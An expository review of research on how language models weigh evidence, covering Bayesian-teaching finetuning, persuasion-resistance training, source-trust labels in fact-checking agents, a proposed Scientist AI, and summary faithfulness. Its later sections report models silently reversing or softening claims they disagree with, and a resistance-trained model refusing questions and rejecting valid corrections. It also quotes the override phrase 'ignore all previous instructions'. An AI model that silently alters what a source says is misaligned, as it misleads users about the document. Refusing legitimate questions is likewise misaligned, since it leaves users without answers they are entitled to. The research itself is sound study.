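Developers rarely train language models specifically to update well. Careful prompts improve discernment somewhat, and a model that can run code can calculate a posterior almost exactly if it knows the probabilities. But neither changes how the model treats evidence by default. Several groups have tried to change this through further training, and one has proposed a different kind of system.

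### Copying an ideal reasoner

Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, trained models to imitate a program that applies Bayes' rule exactly. In their task, the model acts as a booking assistant for a simulated user over five rounds. In each round, the model sees three flights that differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. It recommends one and then learns which one the user wanted. The user gives each of the four features a weight of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 and picks the flight with the highest weighted total. That makes 5⁴ − 1 = 624 possible users, excluding the one whose weights are all 0.

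The model isn't given the user's weights, and one choice reveals little about them. Someone who chooses a $750 direct flight over a $100 flight with two stops probably cares about something other than price, but it could be speed, fewer stops or the departure time. The Bayesian program keeps a probability for each of the 624 users and updates them all after every choice. It predicted the user's choice among new flights 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five.

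Eight off-the-shelf models scored between 37% and 58% after five rounds, and most had hardly improved since the first. Guessing would score 33%, and people averaged 47%. According to Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, models often fall back on simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option.

Qiu and colleagues then finetuned two versions of each of three small models. One version learned from an assistant that always recommended what the user wanted, and the other from the Bayesian program's recommendations, many of which were wrong. The table shows accuracy after the last round, on flights and on two tasks not used in training.

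| Task and model | Original | Trained on correct answers | Trained on the program's guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights, Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Flights, Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Flights, Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |
| Hotels, Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 53% | 66% |
| Hotels, Llama 3 8B | 41% | 56% | 65% |
| Hotels, Qwen 2.5 7B | 36% | 48% | 59% |
| Web shopping, Gemma 2 9B | 54% | 61% | 73% |
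| Web shopping, Llama 3 8B | 59% | 63% | 70% |
| Web shopping, Qwen 2.5 7B | 43% | 66% | 69% |

Models learn more from the ideal program's guesses than from the correct answers, even though some of the guesses are wrong. After one observed choice, even the ideal program is right only 58% of the time, so in about four of ten such examples the correct answer is a flight that the evidence didn't favour. A model trained on the correct answers has to fit these cases even though it could not have worked them out. The program's guess always follows from the evidence, so every example shows how evidence should affect an answer.

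The shopping result matters most in practice, because nobody could write an exact Bayesian program for real products with long descriptions. With 500 real people as users, the finetuned models improved from round to round, unlike the originals. But the advantage of training was smaller and less consistent, because most people like cheap flights and the originals' first guesses were already good.

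In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) tested, mainly on the Gemma models, whether the training had improved the models' beliefs or only their behaviour. They replaced some of a model's activations with ones typical of a user with a known preference, such as a strong dislike of high prices. A model that relies on its beliefs about the user should then change its recommendation exactly when the Bayesian program would. On a scale where chance is 0.5, the model trained on the program's guesses scored 0.77 and the one trained on correct answers scored 0.52.

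They also read each model's credences with probes and did the rest of the calculation exactly. This improved the first model's agreement with the program by only 2 percentage points, but it improved the second model's by 9, so the second model, which was trained on correct answers, had information about the user that it wasn't using. The first model used nearly everything in its credences, and its remaining errors seem to come from the credences themselves. By Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use, the first model is the stronger candidate for having beliefs, although Tsvilodub and colleagues stop short of calling it a genuine Bayesian decision maker.

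The main drawback is that someone has to build the ideal reasoner. Its task was also easy here, because the simulated users always chose what suited them best. The training therefore teaches models to combine trustworthy evidence, but not to discount a bad source. To handle careless or lying sources, the ideal reasoner would need each source's error rate, which is easy to specify in an invented task but unknown for most real sources. Qiu and colleagues also leave open whether larger models, or models that reason in writing, would benefit as much.

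### Training a model to resist and to accept

Arguments are harder to teach this way, because no formula gives the weight of an argument. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, instead used trivia questions with known answers and judged each reply by where it led:

1. Two small models answer a question separately and then debate it for up to four turns.
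2. At each turn, a model writes several replies under different instructions, such as to appeal to logic or emotion, or to be receptive or resistant. The debate branches into a tree.
3. A reply earns a point if its answer is correct, plus all the points earned by the replies that descend from it.
4. When two replies to the same message give different answers, the one with more points becomes the preferred reply.
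5. Training makes the preferred replies more likely than the others, using equal numbers of examples where the model should hold its answer and where it should change it.

The researchers also trained versions on only one kind of example. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 70B. The last column comes from a separate test in which an opponent argues for a falsehood over several rounds.

| Training | Keeps a right answer | Accepts a right correction | Adopts misinformation |
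|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.5% | 60.8% |
| Accepting only | 41.7% | 66.2% | 85.8% |
| Resisting only | 50.7% | 13.7% | 15.1% |
| Both | 80.4% | 68.7% | 22.7% |

The model trained only to resist scored best on the misinformation test but accepted fewer than one in seven valid corrections. In every resistance example, the model already has the right answer and the preferred reply keeps it, so a model can fit all of these examples by never changing its answer, whether or not the challenge is correct. When half the examples reward changing the answer, that rule fits only the other half, and the model has to find something that distinguishes good challenges from bad ones. Putting a warning on every finetuning document has the same weakness, since it gives the model no contrast to learn from.

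Resistance training made the 70B model slightly worse at keeping right answers. In some training runs, it learned to refuse questions altogether. The 8B model didn't have this problem. After resistance training, it kept 54.7% of its right answers, up from 27.1%, but it accepted 19.4% of right corrections, down from 59.2%.

The balanced 8B model seems to have learned to compare its own answer with the proposed one. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues could predict with 95.9% accuracy whether it would switch, using only the probabilities it gave the two answers. The other speaker's apparent confidence made no significant difference. This is a good defence against bluster, and it works for trivia because the models have seen most of the answers in training. But a model that judges a correction by its plausibility would tend to reject surprising truths, and it wasn't trained to judge when to trust a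 source over its own memory.

Balanced training also helped models work together. When an ordinary 70B model debated an 8B model, the pair did much worse if the stronger model answered first, because it was then the first to face objections and often changed its answer. The drop was 82% of the gap between the two models' separate scores, compared with 18% when the 70B model had balanced training.

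### Should a source's label affect the verdict?

Fact-checking systems can search for evidence, label each source as, for example, "high trust" or "low trust", and give the labelled evidence to a model to judge whether it supports a claim. Su, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*, propose that the content of the evidence should determine the verdict, while the labels should affect only how confident the model is and whether it asks for more evidence.

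Their test swaps the high and low labels and leaves every text and source name unchanged. One claim was that US immigration authorities had removed thousands of gang members, and two official sources gave yearly figures of 5,396 and 5,872. With high labels, a small model replied that the evidence supported the claim, with a confidence of 0.95, and did not ask for further search. With low labels, its confidence fell to between 0.3 and 0.5, it asked for more evidence, and its verdict changed to "not enough information". Under the researchers' rule, the model was right to lower its confidence and ask for more evidence, but wrong to change its verdict.

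Across five models and 1,584 claims, confidence and search requests moved in the intended direction in 49 of 50 comparisons. So models can respond to reliability when it is explicitly labelled, even though the names of news sites hardly affected the models that Ashkinaze and colleagues tested. In the main setting, the swap also changed 7.6% of confident verdicts in Qwen3-4B and 10.5% in Qwen3-8B. Reinforcement learning on fact-checking raised the Qwen3-8B figure to 15.0%, although labels were not part of the reward. The training claims may have contributed, because every claim with a low-trust source happened to be false. Most of the changes were to or from "not enough information", but between 13% and 40% were reversals between "supports" and "refutes".

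To fix this, the researchers showed the model each training claim twice, once with the original labels and once with swapped ones, and rewarded it for giving the same verdict both times. They let its confidence and search requests vary. In the 4B model, verdict changes in the main setting fell from 8.9% to 7.8%, while accuracy and the useful responses to labels stayed about the same. The model's verdicts also became more stable when the researchers removed the labels, a change it had never seen in training. But reversals didn't become rarer, and the method had no detectable effect in the 8B model. Stating the rule in the prompt instead made verdicts less stable, mostly because the same prompt advised against committing to a verdict based only on low-trust evidence.

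These are modest gains, and the rule itself is only partly right. Suppose a claim starts at a credence of 0.50 and one source supports it. If the source is right 95% of the time, the credence rises to 0.95, and if it is right 60% of the time, to 0.60. Either way the claim is more likely true than false, so changing the label should affect only the confidence. Now add a second source that contradicts the first:

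| Source that supports the claim | Source that denies it | Warranted credence |
|---|---|---|
| Right 95% of the time | Right 60% of the time | 0.93 |
| Right 60% of the time | Right 95% of the time | 0.07 |

Here the swap should reverse the verdict. The same can happen with a single source when the claim is implausible. If the starting credence is 0.20, the better source raises it to 0.83 and the weaker one only to 0.27. Su and colleagues argue that no weighing by reliability could justify most of the reversals they saw, because these occurred when all the high labels were lowered together. But those sets of evidence could also include sources with medium or unknown labels, which gain relative weight when the high labels are lowered.

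Su and colleagues' best argument for the rule that verdicts should ignore labels is that labels can be outdated or wrong, and an attacker might change them. That is a reason to treat labels as weak evidence, but it justifies ignoring them completely only if "supports" means "this is what the texts say" and the reader also sees the confidence. A system that shows only "true" or "false" should let reliable labels count. They accept that other rules are defensible, so they report reversals and abstentions separately.

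### Separating "someone said it" from "it is true"

A more ambitious proposal would make this distinction in the training data. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest version of Scientist AI, a system that would estimate how likely statements are to be true instead of imitating human text. LawZero, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched in Montreal in June 2025, is developing the system.

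Before training, a program would rewrite the raw text as two kinds of record. Direct measurements, mathematical proofs and the results of running code would become factual statements. Almost everything else would be recorded as something a particular person or publication said, with the source and date. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a forecast that the world will warm by 1.5°C. The data would state that a particular source made the forecast, which is true even if the forecast is wrong.

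Whether the claim itself is true then becomes a hidden variable that the model has to estimate. If S is a source and X a claim,

P(S asserts X) = P(X) × P(S asserts X | X is true) + (1 − P(X)) × P(S asserts X | X is false)

To predict whether a source S will assert a claim X, the model needs to estimate P(X), the probability that X is true, and how likely S is to assert X if it is true and if it is false. An ordinary language model predicts its training texts best by repeating a widespread falsehood as often as they do. The proposed system would have to explain why so many people repeat the claim, and the claim's truth is only one possible explanation.

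A system can also become overconfident by counting copied claims as independent evidence. Suppose ten websites assert a claim with a prior of 0.20, and each assertion is three times as likely if the claim is true. If the sites are independent, the credence should rise above 0.999. If nine of them copied the tenth, it should rise only to 0.43. Records of sources and dates could help the system tell these cases apart. This method requires only a record of who said what, whereas Penman's gradient editing requires someone to decide which documents are false.

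The training would also never reward the model for pleasing a user or for any other consequence of its answers, which would remove the incentive that approval training creates. The model would weigh a user's "I believe X" like any other record of an assertion.

All of this depends on the hidden variables coming to mean what their wording suggests. For most subjects outside science and mathematics, the data would contain few direct measurements, so the model would have to learn what "X is true" means largely from people's assertions. Bengio and colleagues assume that training will usually favor true claims because one fact can explain many different texts, but they say this premise needs testing. Krestnikov's results give some reason for doubt, since training led his small models to favor truth over random errors but not over consistent ones. A widespread and coherent myth is also a compact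 explanation of what people say. However, Krestnikov's models had no information about sources and no separate way to represent truth.

Most of the system has been proposed but not built. The technical paper gives requirements for the program that rewrites the text, but no working algorithm. Its main results on accuracy hold as computing power grows without limit, and it excludes data selected to mislead. LawZero suggests that an instruction such as "ignore all previous instructions" would have little effect on the system, which would record it only as something someone wrote. But the paper leaves such attacks to future work. LawZero's list of research contains overviews of the proposal and an experiment on existing models, but no trained Scientist AI. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from NVIDIA for training and evaluating core components at scale.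 In November, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* still described the system as something researchers were building.

### When a model corrects a document without saying so

Keeping assertion apart from truth also matters in a much more ordinary task, which is telling a user what a document says. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, wrote 940 pairs of short reports that differed only in their central claim. One version agreed with what models generally believe and the other contradicted it. They asked 22 models and intermediate training versions to summarise each report. A summary counted as faithful if it gave the claim as written, with or without a separate disclaimer. The researchers then measured

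faithfulness gap = share of faithful summaries when the claim agrees − share when it conflicts

Every model had a gap, from 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. The gap was close to zero on political and moral subjects, where the models had no firm view. Within each model family, larger models were less faithful to claims they disagreed with. Llama 3.1's gap was 7.2 points at 8 billion parameters and 26.1 at 70 billion, and asking the larger model to reason first increased its gap to 40.7.

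The gap does not show an important difference between models. On reports with harmful or socially sensitive claims, the 70B version of Tulu 3, an open model, reversed the claim without any signal in 46.9% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest overall gap, but it silently reversed the claim in only 1.3% of cases on such reports. In 46.6% it refused to write a summary, which is inconvenient but lets the reader know that something is missing.

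Outright reversal may also be rare in practice. The test reports presented their claims as the findings of large studies, and falsehoods are not usually presented this way. When seven models summarized 328 real posts containing health misinformation, 37% to 46% of their summaries were unfaithful, almost always because they softened the post's claim, for example by changing "proves" to "claims". Only 2 of 4,592 responses reversed a claim.

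Much of the problem arises when developers train models on preferences between answers. In Tulu 3 70B, the gap grew from 4.2 to 31.2 points during this training. Faithful summaries of harmful claims may count as harmful answers in the preference data. When the researchers trained their own 8B model without safety examples, its faithfulness on sensitive reports improved by 7.5 points. But the overall gap hardly changed, partly because the model became less faithful to documents with factual or mathematical errors. So safety training explains only part of the effect, and a model's confidence in its own knowledge probably explains much of the rest.

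Changing the preferences was more effective. When the researchers rebuilt the training pairs so that the preferred response faithfully summarized a claim the model rejects, the gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points. Instructing models to be faithful helped most of them but made 5 of 15 worse. Without the instruction, Gemma 3 12B often repeated a sensitive claim and added a disclaimer. The instruction forbade adding any opinion or knowledge, which ruled out disclaimers, and the model's faithfulness in reporting these claims fell by 26.3 points.

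A disclaimer is usually the best way for a model to handle such a document. The model can write that the report concludes X, then say separately that X contradicts other evidence and why. The reader can then check both the report's claim and the model's objection. Silent correction hides both, and it does the most damage when the model is wrong. Suppose a model with an out-of-date belief summarises a true report of a change and silently restores the old claim. It would have written the same summary whatever the report had found, so the summary gives the reader no evidence about whether the change happened. A reader who sees three documents altered this way will mistake one old belief for three independent confirmations.

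Open disagreement also has a drawback, because it leaves a harmful claim in the text, where someone can copy it without the disclaimer. Zahraei and colleagues limit their argument to requests to report what a source says. If a user asks whether to drink bleach, the model should say no. Requests that combine reporting with advice are harder, as when a patient asks for a summary of a web page to help her decide on a treatment. She needs the disclaimer next to the claim so that she sees it before acting, but she also needs to know what the page recommends so that she can recognise the same advice elsewhere.
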